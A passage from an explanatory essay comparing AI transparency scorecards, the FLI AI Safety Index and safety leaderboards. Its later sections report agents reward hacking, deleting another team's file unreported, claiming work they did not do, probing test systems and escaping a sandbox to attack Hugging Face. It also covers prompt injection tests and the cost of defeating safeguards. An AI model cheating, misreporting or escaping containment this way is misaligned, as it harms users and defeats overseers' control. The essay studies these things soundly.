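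The comparison is imperfect because the newcomers had volunteered, and half of them had released their models openly, compared with three of the eight repeat developers. Open developers tend to score higher. Still, the comparison suggests that a detailed questionnaire, with researchers available to explain what would earn a point, raised scores more than having previously ranked low. The prospect of a public ranking may have persuaded companies to fill in the questionnaire, but customers may have too, since some developers told the researchers that they took part because customers had asked about transparency.

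Bommasani and colleagues claim only that the index "likely contributes" to the improvement alongside other pressures. They say companies seldom reveal why they change their practices.

### How much of the fall in 2025 was real

The mean score fell by 17 points in 2025, and about 11 of those points came from changes in which companies the index covered. The nine companies in both the 2024 and 2025 editions fell by only 6 points on average, from 55.3 to 49.2. The five developers that left the index had averaged about 63, while the four that joined (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5, with xAI and Midjourney tied for last at 14.

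None of the four new companies wrote its own report, which probably lowered their scores. Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as those whose reports the researchers wrote. Part of that gap exists because companies that don't write reports tend to be more secretive, and part because researchers can't find information that a company has never published.

The remaining 6 points reflect both harder questions and real withdrawals. In the first two editions, a developer could earn a point for capabilities by stating that its model was capable of "text generation". The 2025 edition requires the developer to name the capabilities it specifically trained the model to have. A company must also now publish the code and prompts for its tests to earn a point for letting outsiders reproduce them. But some questions became easier. Developers need to name only their five largest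 sources of each kind of data, and they can earn a point for environmental figures by explaining that a named supplier holds them.

Six companies have scores in all three editions:

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Mean | 36 | 54 | 43 |

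The new questions could easily account for the small falls in Amazon's, Anthropic's and Google's scores. Anthropic also didn't write its own report in 2025, although it responded at length to the one the researchers wrote. Harder questions are a less convincing explanation for Meta's 29-point fall, because IBM answered the same questions as Meta and rose from 64 to 95, the highest score in the index's history.

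There is also direct evidence that some companies stopped disclosing information they had previously published. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), Meta released no technical report for its flagship model, Llama 4. Meta had published which kinds of harmful request Llama 2 should refuse, but Wan and colleagues found no equivalent for Llama 4. In 2024 OpenAI described how it detected and banned people who misused GPT-4, but its document for o3, the model in the 2025 index, contains much less about enforcement. OpenAI also stopped naming the company that supplied its computing power. Even AI21 Labs, which ranked third overall in 2025, no longer disclosed how much training data, computing power or energy went into its model.

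Mistral's fall from 55 to 18 is the hardest to interpret. In 2024 Mistral wrote its own report on Mistral 7B, which anyone could download. In 2025 the researchers wrote the report on Medium 3, which Mistral keeps closed. The company did become more secretive about its flagship, but the choice of flagship also affects the score. In 2024 companies chose their own, and Bommasani and colleagues warned that a developer could raise its score by choosing its most transparent model.

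### Cheap gains that didn't last?

A sceptic could conclude from the index's record that companies made easy disclosures and soon abandoned them. Many of the 2024 gains were easy. The share of available points that developers earned for describing their data workers rose from 17% to 50%, largely because several developers said they used no outside workers. The share for policies on model behaviour rose from 23% to 69%, and a company could earn those points just by saying whether it had such a policy and how it enforced it.

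Developers tended to answer the easiest questions about safety. Twelve of the 14 described their models' risks, but only five earned the point for evaluating unintentional harm, and only four earned the one for evaluating deliberate misuse. Of the eight developers also scored in 2023, only AI21 Labs improved its score on safeguards. However, the share of points earned for disclosing computing power rose from 17% to 51%, even though those disclosures can help rivals and draw attention to a company's energy use.

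The scores fit the second half of the sceptic's story less well. The companies that gained the most in 2024 mostly kept their gains. Despite the new questions, AI21 Labs scored 41 points higher in 2025 than in 2023, and Amazon 27 points higher, though the case of AI21 Labs also shows that a company with a high score in 2025 may not still be publishing the same facts. Of the six companies scored in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI lost the most between 2024 and 2025. Their combined gain from 2023 to 2024 was only 7 points, so they fell much too far to have dropped only what they had hurriedly disclosed for the index. Mistral fell further than either, but it has no 2023 score, so it is unclear how much of its 2024 total was new.

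Despite the withdrawals, safety-related disclosure also improved on model security. Eight of the 13 companies in the 2025 edition disclosed how they protect their models from theft. An earlier study had found that, of 16 companies that promised the US government they would secure their models, 11 had published nothing about it by the end of 2024. The two groups of companies differ, but Wan and colleagues say the index led some companies to make new disclosures about model security.

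Companies have become less willing to take part. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 74% of the companies contacted agreed to write reports in 2024, but only 30% did in 2025. Refusing no longer guaranteed that a company would be left out of the index, since the researchers scored six important developers that had declined. Microsoft, which had a score in 2024, declined in 2025 and was left out.

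### What Wan and colleagues think drives the scores

Wan and colleagues give industry-wide incentives a limited role, as part of the explanation for the low average score. Copyright lawsuits make it risky to reveal training data, and companies that have invested heavily in computing power see the details as a competitive advantage. Competition to build better models therefore discourages companies from disclosing information that would raise their scores. Google told the researchers that publishing its computing power figures could give competitors an idea of its approach, and Anthropic said it withheld information on 27 indicators to protect its competitive advantage.

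But companies' scores differ more than these pressures can explain. IBM earned all 34 points for disclosing what went into its model, while Mistral and Midjourney earned none. Wan and colleagues conclude that scores mainly reflect how much each company chooses to prioritise transparency.

That choice may depend on who the customers are. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68 points, compared with 30 for the seven that serve both businesses and consumers. A business that builds a product on another company's model takes on some of the model's risks, so it has a reason to ask questions. IBM may also have had less to lose by answering. It put the total cost of its model at about $10 million. The models that probably took the most computing power to train came from the companies that disclosed least about how much they used.

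Wan and colleagues suggest that big companies share an incentive to avoid a particularly low transparency rank but have little reason to aim for a high one. Five of the largest developers, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all scored between 31 and 46. All five belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, but the researchers know of no evidence that the forum coordinates what its members disclose.

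The scores offer some support. The five companies averaged 38 in both 2023 and 2025, while the gap between the highest and lowest shrank from 42 points to 15. But most of that narrowing came from Amazon, which rose from 12 to 39. The other four were 18 points apart in 2023 and 15 points apart in 2025, and their order had exactly reversed. Amazon's rise is what one would expect if it wanted to avoid being last. Meta's fall is harder to explain by rank. A complacent leader would let its score slip only until a rival got close, but Meta dropped from first to last among the six long-standing companies.

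No 2026 edition of the index had appeared by early December 2026. The version that Wan and colleagues published in a journal that year is the 2025 edition. A separate report from the nonprofit Partnership on AI, described in AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026), covers how well 13 providers document the effects of their models after release. The next edition of the index may show how much a legal requirement can increase disclosure beyond what a ranking achieves alone. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, with penalties from August 2026. Wan and colleagues expect this to raise scores on training data, which most companies have kept secret through all three editions.

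## Scorecards of AI companies and the AI Safety Index

The transparency index measures how much companies disclose. Several other scorecards are meant to grade how well companies manage risk, though most of their evidence also comes from what companies choose to publish.

One of the first scorecards appeared just before the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023. On 27 October the British government listed 42 practices that developers of the most advanced AI should follow, and six companies published their safety policies the same day at its request. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues compared the policies with the list in *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*. A team of 15 researchers gave two points where a policy met a practice, one where it might and none where it didn't. Anthropic earned 82% of the points, Google DeepMind and Microsoft 75%,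 OpenAI 74%, Amazon 58% and Meta 48%.

Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues hoped the comparison would encourage a race to the top, but they also called for regulation. Their percentages depend on how the government worded its list and how companies read it. All six companies met the practice of doing research to advance AI safety, which suggested to the researchers that the wording was too vague. Anthropic lost most of its points on controls over training data, apparently because it thought the government was asking only about users' data. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft lost most of theirs because they hadn't yet published their own policies for adding safeguards as models become more capable.

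At an AI summit in Seoul in 2024, companies publicly pledged to write such safety frameworks, with thresholds for unacceptable risk and conditions for pausing development. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, set up a public tracker of whether the signatories had kept the pledge. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) reported that all six companies it covered had signed, but only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published a framework. Meta and xAI had done so by July 2026, but the Chinese company Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, had not.

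It is easier to check whether a framework exists than to judge its quality. SaferAI, a risk-management nonprofit, rates the frameworks on how well they identify risks, set measurable thresholds, plan safeguards and assign responsibility. Zach Stein-Perlman, who had worked on the 2023 scoring, ran a broader scorecard called AI Lab Watch, which evaluated what companies were doing to avert catastrophic risks. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), SaferAI last updated its ratings in July 2026, but AI Lab Watch had not been updated since 15 September 2025. Its scores therefore do not reflect companies' improvements or declines after that date.

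### How the AI Safety Index works

The Future of Life Institute has published four editions of its AI Safety Index since December 2024. The July 2026 edition, still the latest in early December, uses 37 indicators grouped into six domains. Each indicator is a topic on which the institute's staff collect evidence, such as whether outsiders test a model before its release.

| Domain | Indicators | Examples | Best grade, July 2026 | Companies with an F (of 9) |
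|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous abilities, outside testing | C+ | 4 |
| Current harms | 9 | Safety test results, privacy, incidents, military use | B- | 2 |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | Thresholds, safeguards, who is responsible | B- | 2 |
| Existential safety | 4 | Plans and research for controlling future AI | D+ | 6 |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | Legal structure, protection for whistleblowers | B | 4 |
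| Information sharing | 10 | Published instructions for models, incident reports, lobbying | B+ | 0 |

The staff choose companies mainly by how capable their models are, and include at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia. They gather public documents, news reports and test results, and send each company a survey, which had 35 questions in 2026. They then pass the evidence to seven outside experts.

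Each expert gives companies a letter grade in each domain that the expert knows well. The institute sets no fixed weights, so the experts decide how much each indicator matters. The institute then converts the letters to numbers, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+, and averages the experts' grades within each domain. It averages the six domain scores to get the company's overall score, then converts that score back to a letter.

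Because the overall score is a plain average of the domain grades, a company can make up for a failure in one domain with good grades in others. A company with an F for existential safety and a B in everything else would score 2.5, a C+, which is higher than any company except Anthropic has scored. Requiring a minimum grade in each domain would prevent this.

A small change in score can also look large when it crosses a grade boundary. OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C in July 2026 because its score dropped from 2.31 to 2.28, just below the 2.3 that a C+ requires.

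### Absolute grades and relative headlines

Since the first edition, the institute has told its experts to grade against an absolute scale. In 2024 it considered giving an extra third of a point to companies with far fewer staff or much weaker models, similar to the handicaps that Lazear and Rosen proposed for uneven contests. It dropped the idea to keep the grading simple.

Comparison still affects the grades, because the staff look for indicators that separate the companies. In 2024 the Future of Life Institute left out precautions if it lacked conclusive evidence that companies differed on them. It says it can't assess, for example, how much companies spend on protecting their models from theft, because they rarely disclose it. Some precautions that matter a great deal for safety may therefore not affect the grades.

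The institute's key findings lead with the ranking, but journalists have paid less attention to rank than one might expect. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026 Edition* (2026) collects press headlines, including "The Latest AI Safety Rankings Are In. Nobody Gets an A" and others about the industry falling short. The summary of Digital Journal's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026), a story from the news agency AFP, mentioned both Anthropic's first place and the industry's failure to address existential threats. The previous December, Kulp's *It's 'kind of jarring'* (2025) focused on the very low grades of Meta, DeepSeek and xAI.

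Letter grades probably help here, because a grade is as short as a rank and most readers know that a C+ is mediocre. But even with an absolute scale, people can turn a relative result into an absolute claim. In *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, Krishan (2026) introduced Anthropic as "the safest AI company in the world", a description that could fit a company with any grade.

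### Scores in the four editions

The table gives each company's overall score in the four editions. The July 2025 scores come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025), and the December 2025 scores come from its *AI Safety Index Winter 2025 Edition* (2025).

| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 (C) | 2.64 (C+) | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) |
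| OpenAI | 1.32 (D+) | 2.10 (C) | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 (D+) | 1.76 (C-) | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | 0.65 (F) | 1.06 (D) | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) |
| Z.ai (Zhipu AI) | 1.11 (D) | 0.62 (F) | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D-) |
| xAI | 0.75 (D-) | 1.23 (D) | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) |
| DeepSeek | – | 0.37 (F) | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | 0.98 (D-) | 0.87 (D-) |
| Mistral | – | – | – | 0.33 (F) |

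Anthropic has led every time, and its score has barely moved since July 2025. Its earlier gain of 0.51 points is weak evidence of better practice, because most of it came from one domain that the institute had redesigned. In 2024 the transparency domain covered lobbying, testimony to lawmakers and scores on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, among other things, and Anthropic got a D+. By July 2025 the domain was called information sharing and instead covered topics such as the instructions companies give their models. Anthropic got an A-, which added about 0.4 to its overall score. Google DeepMind's rise from a D to a B in the same domain accounted for more than its entire overall gain of 0.21.

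The tournament model predicts that a leader will work harder as its closest rival catches up. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI shrank from 0.54 points in July 2025 to 0.38 a year later, but Anthropic's score hardly changed. Anthropic may have become complacent, or it may have had few easy ways to improve. It already had a B+ for information sharing, so it had little left to gain from disclosure. Raising its D+ for existential safety to a B would add almost 0.3 to its overall score, but that would require a credible plan for controlling AI far more capable than today's, which no company has. The best grade in that domain is a D+, the same as in 2024.

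The experts may also expect more than they did in 2024. Higher expectations make the scores harder to compare over time, but they aren't necessarily unfair. A precaution that was adequate for the models of 2024 may be inadequate for models that can find and exploit unknown software flaws on their own, as Anthropic's Mythos did in 2026. If grades are based on the level of risk, a company with unchanged precautions should get a lower grade as its models become more dangerous. A company could then improve its practices and still get the same score.

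The index has done little to improve the lowest-scoring companies. Between the first edition and the fourth, the average score of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind rose by 0.65, while that of Meta, xAI and Z.ai rose by 0.11. In the electricity experiments, the heaviest users responded most to comparison, perhaps because they had the easiest savings to make. Low-scoring companies in the index could also make easy improvements, such as publishing a framework, but several have left them undone for years.

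### How Meta climbed two places

In December 2025, Meta ranked sixth with a score of 1.10, just behind Z.ai (1.12) and xAI (1.17). By July, Meta had risen to fourth with 1.32, while Z.ai had dropped to 0.88 and xAI to 0.65.

Meta could have risen two places to fourth with a higher, unchanged or lower score. The next company scored only 0.88, so Meta would still have come fourth if its score had stayed at 1.10 or fallen by almost a fifth, to 0.89. Its actual score of 1.32 would also have put it ahead of Z.ai and xAI if they had kept their December scores.

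Meta's overall grade rose from a D to a D+. Part of the gain came from information sharing, where its grade rose from D- to D+. Completing the survey is one of the indicators in that domain. The institute had advised Meta in December to complete it, and Meta did so for the first time in the next edition. Its grade for safety frameworks also rose, from D+ to C-.

Meta's grade for current harms, the domain closest to what happens when people use the models, fell from D+ to D-. The institute had just added indicators on safety incidents and military use, so the lower grade may partly reflect older problems that were not counted before. One reviewer mentioned a $375 million jury finding over children's safety.

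Of the eight companies graded in both editions, only Meta gained points, and the other seven lost some. This could mean that practices got worse across the industry, but the panel also changed, with two experts leaving and one joining. If the new panel was stricter with everyone, Meta's rank is a better guide to its efforts than its score because, as Holmström argued, comparing competitors removes the effect of what they have in common. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check whether the experts who stayed gave lower marks than before.

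### What earns a better grade

Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks has risen with each edition, from D+ to C, C+ and B-. The latest rise came after Anthropic gave up its promise to pause unilaterally if its models became too dangerous. One reviewer wrote that this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". But the panel found Anthropic's framework the most detailed, with clear definitions and procedures for outside review, and the experts may have thought that these improvements outweighed the lost promise. Even so, a grade that covers both how many procedures a company lists and its willingness to stop can rise when the commitment to stop, which is more important, gets weaker.

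A company could game the index without deceiving anyone. In 2024 the institute lowered the transparency grade by one step for companies that didn't engage with its survey. In 2026 it reported that companies with no framework received a little credit for having signed safety commitments, which one reviewer called "generic". The institute also lists ways for each company to raise future scores "with relatively modest effort". Some of these would be worthwhile, but a company that wants a better grade with the least effort will start with the ones that only require writing a document.

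The advice about whistleblowers shows how this can work. In July 2025 OpenAI was the only company in the index that had published its full whistleblowing policy, and it did so only after news reports about its restrictive exit agreements. The Future of Life Institute advised Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI to publish theirs too. Anthropic promised a public version by December and had published one by July 2026. Google DeepMind and Meta had shared some details but not their full policies.

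This is some evidence for a race to the top, since the institute used the best performer as the reference point and one rival caught up. But Anthropic may have had other reasons to publish, and a policy doesn't guarantee that whistleblowers are treated well. Reviewers found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba with whistleblowers didn't match their policies. Meta, for instance, was still enforcing an agreement that barred someone from criticising it.

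The same July 2025 list included a request to every company for a first concrete plan, "however imperfect", for controlling AI at least as capable as humans. A year later, the panel found that even the three leading companies had "no explicit safety strategy".

The institute acknowledges that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice. It can't verify most of what companies report, so a careful but secretive company can score below a careless one that writes well. This may particularly affect Chinese companies. In 2025 the institute described its method as "rather Western-centric", because it rewards voluntary self-governance, while Chinese companies answer more to government rules. It now gives reviewers a summary of those rules. DeepSeek had no published framework at any point, yet its score rose from 0.37 to 1.02 and fell to 0.47 within a year. Swings that large suggest that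 the lower half of the ranking depends heavily on who grades and what they emphasise.

Some of the panel's views also affect what counts as safe. Axios points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that its panel includes prominent researchers and advocates who share its concerns. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. A company could be very careful with its models and still disagree with that call.

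### When scorecards disagree

The 2023 policy scoring and the first transparency index appeared within days of each other. Meta came last in the policy scoring but, as Fortune (2023) reported, first in the transparency index. Two scorecards published in December 2025 agreed with each other much more closely.

| Company | Policy scoring, October 2023 | Transparency index, October 2023 | AI Safety Index, December 2025 | Transparency index, December 2025 |
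|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | 36 | 2.67 | 46 |
| Google or Google DeepMind | 75% | 40 | 2.08 | 41 |
| OpenAI | 74% | 48 | 2.31 | 35 |
| Amazon | 58% | 12 | – | 39 |
| Meta | 48% | 54 | 1.10 | 31 |
| xAI | – | – | 1.17 | 14 |

Meta's opposite results in 2023 had much to do with its decision to let anyone download its flagship model. Developers that do so tend to score well on transparency. But people who have downloaded a model can remove its safeguards, and the developer can't see what they do with it or withdraw it. Meta lost most of its points in the policy scoring for security and for preventing misuse. The two scorecards differed less on the facts than on whether they rewarded openness or control.

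If a company's rank depends on the scorecard, it can cite the one that ranks it highest, which weakens the pressure from all of them. The rankings matched more closely in 2025, which reduces that problem for the largest companies, but this was partly because Meta disclosed much less about its newer flagship model. Five companies are also too few to show that the scorecards now measure the same thing. The three companies ranked highest for transparency in 2025, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, weren't in the AI Safety Index.

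When these scorecards rank the same company first, they agree partly because the AI Safety Index draws on the others. For safety frameworks, it uses SaferAI's criteria and some of its evidence, and in July 2025 it imported SaferAI's whole assessment. It also uses AI Lab Watch's list of safety research, which the Index's staff have extended since Stein-Perlman stopped updating it. The Index's 2024 edition counted the transparency index as an indicator.

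The scorecards agree less about how well the top company performs. In December 2025 the institute's panel gave Anthropic a C+ for safety frameworks. At about the same time, Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic's framework 34%, which would be an F on the scale that Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues had used in 2023. This fits the argument that experts find it easier to agree on a ranking than on a standard. A regulator would therefore have to decide whose grading to trust before taking a pass mark from any of these scorecards.

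### How companies respond, and what the institute hopes for

Companies have responded most clearly by taking part in the survey. In 2024, only xAI and Zhipu gave substantive answers. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta pointed to documents they had already published, and OpenAI declined to support the project. Three of seven companies answered in July 2025, five of eight in December 2025 and five of nine in July 2026. Over the same period, companies became much less willing to write reports for the transparency index.

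Max Tegmark, the MIT professor who chairs the institute, told Axios that the growing participation "shows that they care" and that the survey was already affecting discussions inside companies. Participation probably isn't a reliable sign that a company cares. xAI answered the first three surveys, yet reviewers in 2026 found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team, and it then stopped answering in the edition that gave it an F. Outsiders can't observe discussions inside companies, though Anthropic's whistleblowing policy is the kind of change such discussions might produce.

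Companies' public replies have tended to avoid the details of the grades. Mousicos reported in *Top AI Companies Are Falling Short on Safety* that OpenAI and Google had released statements about their commitment to safety. Mistral, which came last in July 2026, replied more substantially, telling Axios that the index penalises companies that let customers download and adapt their models, because those customers can add whatever safety controls they need. It also argued that openly available models are a check on a few companies deciding in private what is safe for everyone.

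Mistral has a point about some indicators. One is whether a company prevents customers from removing safeguards by retraining a model, which is very hard once customers have their own copy. But Z.ai and Alibaba, which also release models openly, got a C- for current harms, while Mistral got an F. Mistral also hadn't published a safety framework or answered the survey, and it could have done both while still releasing its models openly.

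The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) argues that the market often rewards profit over safety, and that making companies' practices visible and comparable counters this by putting their reputations at stake. In *Major AI Companies Have 'Significant Gaps' in Safety Measures*, the press release for the first edition, Hardin (2024) made a race-to-the-top argument for such indexes, in which an outside organization ranks the companies, highlights good practices and encourages competitors to adopt them.

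But the institute doesn't think reputation is enough. One of its reviewers warned in 2026 that companies could market their products as safer than the alternatives when the differences on the largest risks are marginal. Sabina Nong, who led the evidence collection, told Krishan that corporate self-governance is inadequate and that companies will keep taking back their promises. In the same article, Tegmark said that a company that stopped alone would lose to its competitors, so the only solution was binding standards for everyone.

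Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has served on all four panels, proposed such a standard in the December 2025 edition. He asked companies to prove that they could keep the annual risk of losing control of their AI to one in a hundred million, in line with requirements for nuclear reactors. He said that companies instead admit the risk could be one in ten or even one in three. If those figures are roughly right, the highest-ranked company is about as far from Russell's standard as the lowest-ranked.

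## Leaderboards that test AI models for safety

A *leaderboard* ranks AI models by how they behave when testers give them all the same tasks. Publishing a document can raise a company's grade on most scorecards, but not its place on a leaderboard. Testers can usually buy access to a model like any other customer, so they don't need the developer to answer a survey, and they can add new models soon after release.

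Leaderboards miss much of what scorecards cover. Testing a released model can't show whether thieves could steal it, whether staff can safely report problems, or what stronger models the company uses internally. The AI Safety Index uses both kinds of evidence, counting test results towards its grade for current harms.

Developers used to choose most of their own safety tests, which made their models hard to compare. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey that counted 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018. By March 2024, evaluations of the most advanced models had used only 12 of them. Kaiyom and colleagues, at Stanford, tested 24 models on the same five benchmarks, which cover topics such as violence, fraud and discrimination.

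The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, launched a dashboard with a broader ranking in late 2025. According to its *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, the dashboard's Risk Index averages six tests on a scale from 0 to 100, where lower is safer. One test measures how readily a model answers dangerous questions about viruses, another how easily people can pressure it into lying, and a third how much harm it does in text-based adventure games. Claude Opus 4.5 came first with 33.6. Because the Risk Index averages its scores, as the AI Safety Index does, a model could offset dangerous virology answers by behaving well in adventure games.

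### How often agents cheat

The AI security company Gray Swan launched a larger set of rankings, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, on 1 December 2026. The tracker's 17 benchmarks cover hazards from chemical and biological misuse to flattery of users. Gray Swan's researchers write the tests, run new models through them and publish every result. They keep the test items private so that the items don't end up in training data.

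The benchmark that drew most of the press coverage measures *reward hacking*, or getting a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended. Gray Swan ran it on 20 models working as agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks on their own. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 software environments, with five runs of each variant. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches its goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared store, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting it. A model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the scenarios.

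| Model or group | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google DeepMind) | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four models that anyone can download | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google DeepMind) | 62.8% |

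The test clearly separates the top of the table from the bottom, but it orders the leaders less reliably because the confidence intervals are wide. The interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

A single grade for each company would hide some of these differences. Google DeepMind came third of nine companies in the July 2026 AI Safety Index, yet its models range from 8.0% to the worst score in the test. Its newest models also do much better on another Gray Swan benchmark, which tests *indirect prompt injection*, where an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, Gemini 4 Argon had the best score. The chance that at least one of 15 attacks would succeed was 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% for Nvidia's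 Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

The same article reports that Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder, hopes the tracker will start a race to the top. It is too early to tell whether developers will respond. Anthropic reduced the cheating rate from 14.1% in Claude Opus 5 to 4.1% in Opus 5.5 before the tracker appeared, so developers evidently have other reasons to work on the problem, such as customers not wanting an agent that deletes their colleagues' files.

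### When every model cheats

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, studied cheating in July 2026 without setting out to rank anyone. It gave models cybersecurity tasks with a defined scope and rules, and used an AI monitor to look for attempts to break them. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it tested for this attempted to cheat, although nobody had prompted them to. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, gives the rates for the five models, each of which had 475 runs:

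| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |

Claude Mythos Preview would rank first on a leaderboard, though it tried to cheat in about one run in 13. The true cheating rates may be higher because the monitor misses some attempts.

*Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do* reports a similar result for honesty. In that study, NolanSmyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 agents to review collections of files. In two-thirds of the runs, the agent left some files unopened, and in about four-fifths of those runs it didn't tell the user. Every agent did this at least some of the time, so even the best of the 12 could mislead its user.

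The level is also hard to determine because it depends heavily on the test. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, which covered 13 models, found rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for a DeepSeek model. The 0% means that the model took none of the shortcuts that test offered.

A small change in a test's wording can change how a model behaves. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) told GPT-6 Astra that the task was to test "your ability to play chess" and left a chess program available. The model used the program in all 20 attempts. When Hoang added a definition saying that the model's own ability meant its own reasoning, the model used the program in none of five attempts. Depending on the wording, the model looks either like a habitual cheat or honest, though it may have misunderstood what the first version allowed.

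A percentage also doesn't measure how serious the cheating was. One of AISI's tasks was impossible to solve because of a configuration error. The model given this task tried to reach AISI's own test systems from an outside service and set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but it counts the same in the statistics as looking up an answer online. Faisal describes another case that July, in which OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

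### The cost of defeating a model's safeguards

When a model cheats, it mostly harms the customer, so customers have a reason to choose models that cheat less. They have much less reason to choose a model for its safeguards against weapons misuse, so a public ranking of those safeguards could make more difference than a ranking of cheating, but only if someone other than customers acts on it.

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, published a leaderboard of AI models' security in July 2026. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) explains that developers usually describe a model's safeguards by comparing them with those of its predecessor, which shows whether the safeguards have improved but not whether they are strong. FAR.AI instead tested four leading models under identical conditions. It estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a reliable way past each model's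 safeguards against chemical, biological and cyber misuse. The estimated costs differed by more than a hundredfold. Two models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, withstood everything the testers tried, so their estimates are only minimums.

A cost in dollars also shows changes that a rank would not, such as every model becoming cheaper to defeat. FAR.AI acknowledges that the estimates assume a low-effort attacker using its tools, and that an expert would find more vulnerabilities. It also left some known attacks out of the tests, and it warns that passing them does not certify a model as secure.

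FAR.AI argues that the public's safety depends largely on the available models with the weakest safeguards, because someone refused by one model can try another. A race to the top therefore helps here only if the developers at the bottom improve too, which is an argument for a minimum standard.

### A floor made of rivals' defences

FAR.AI published its Minimal Standard for Safeguards with the leaderboard. The standard lists the kinds of attack that any frontier model should withstand, and includes only attacks that at least one developer's defences already stop. It is thus partly absolute and partly relative, because it sets the same requirement for every model but bases that requirement on what developers have already achieved.

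The standard is hard to dismiss as impractical because a competitor already meets each part of it. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require it when they buy AI systems, or use it to decide which models need the most testing. Governments could do either without first settling how much risk is acceptable, which would probably take a long time. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, found no agreed way to tell whether safeguards work, or how much stronger they should become as models grow more capable.

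The drawback of a relative standard is that it stops rising if the best developers stop improving. The others could then catch up until every model passed. If someone invented an attack that worked on every model, the standard couldn't require protection against it until at least one developer had built a defence. Meanwhile, models would keep gaining knowledge and skill, so safeguards of the same strength would be guarding more dangerous abilities. The risk to the public could therefore rise even if every developer met the standard.

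FAR.AI says it will keep the leaderboard current and "continue to raise the Standard as attacks and defenses evolve". The current version, 1.0, covers a base set of popular techniques and systematic ways of combining them. The plan requires only one developer to respond to each new attack, which is much easier to achieve than improvement across the whole industry. FAR.AI can also put pressure on developers by testing their models against new attacks and publishing the results. But the announcement doesn't say when the standard will be raised or what level of protection it must eventually reach.

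If governments made the standard compulsory, the leading companies' incentives would also change, though it is hard to predict how. A company that had built an expensive new defence might welcome a rule that forced its rivals to pay for one too. Or the leading companies might avoid introducing new defences, since they could be required to keep them permanently. Pollution law, which has long based limits on what the cleanest plants achieve, faces the same problem.

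The standard is better protected against a decline in developers' safety practices. If a leading developer removed a defence, version 1.0 would still require other models to withstand the same attacks, and that developer might no longer meet the standard. The baseline would drift only if FAR.AI rewrote the standard to match weaker practice, which anyone could see by comparing the versions.

### Better scores without safer models

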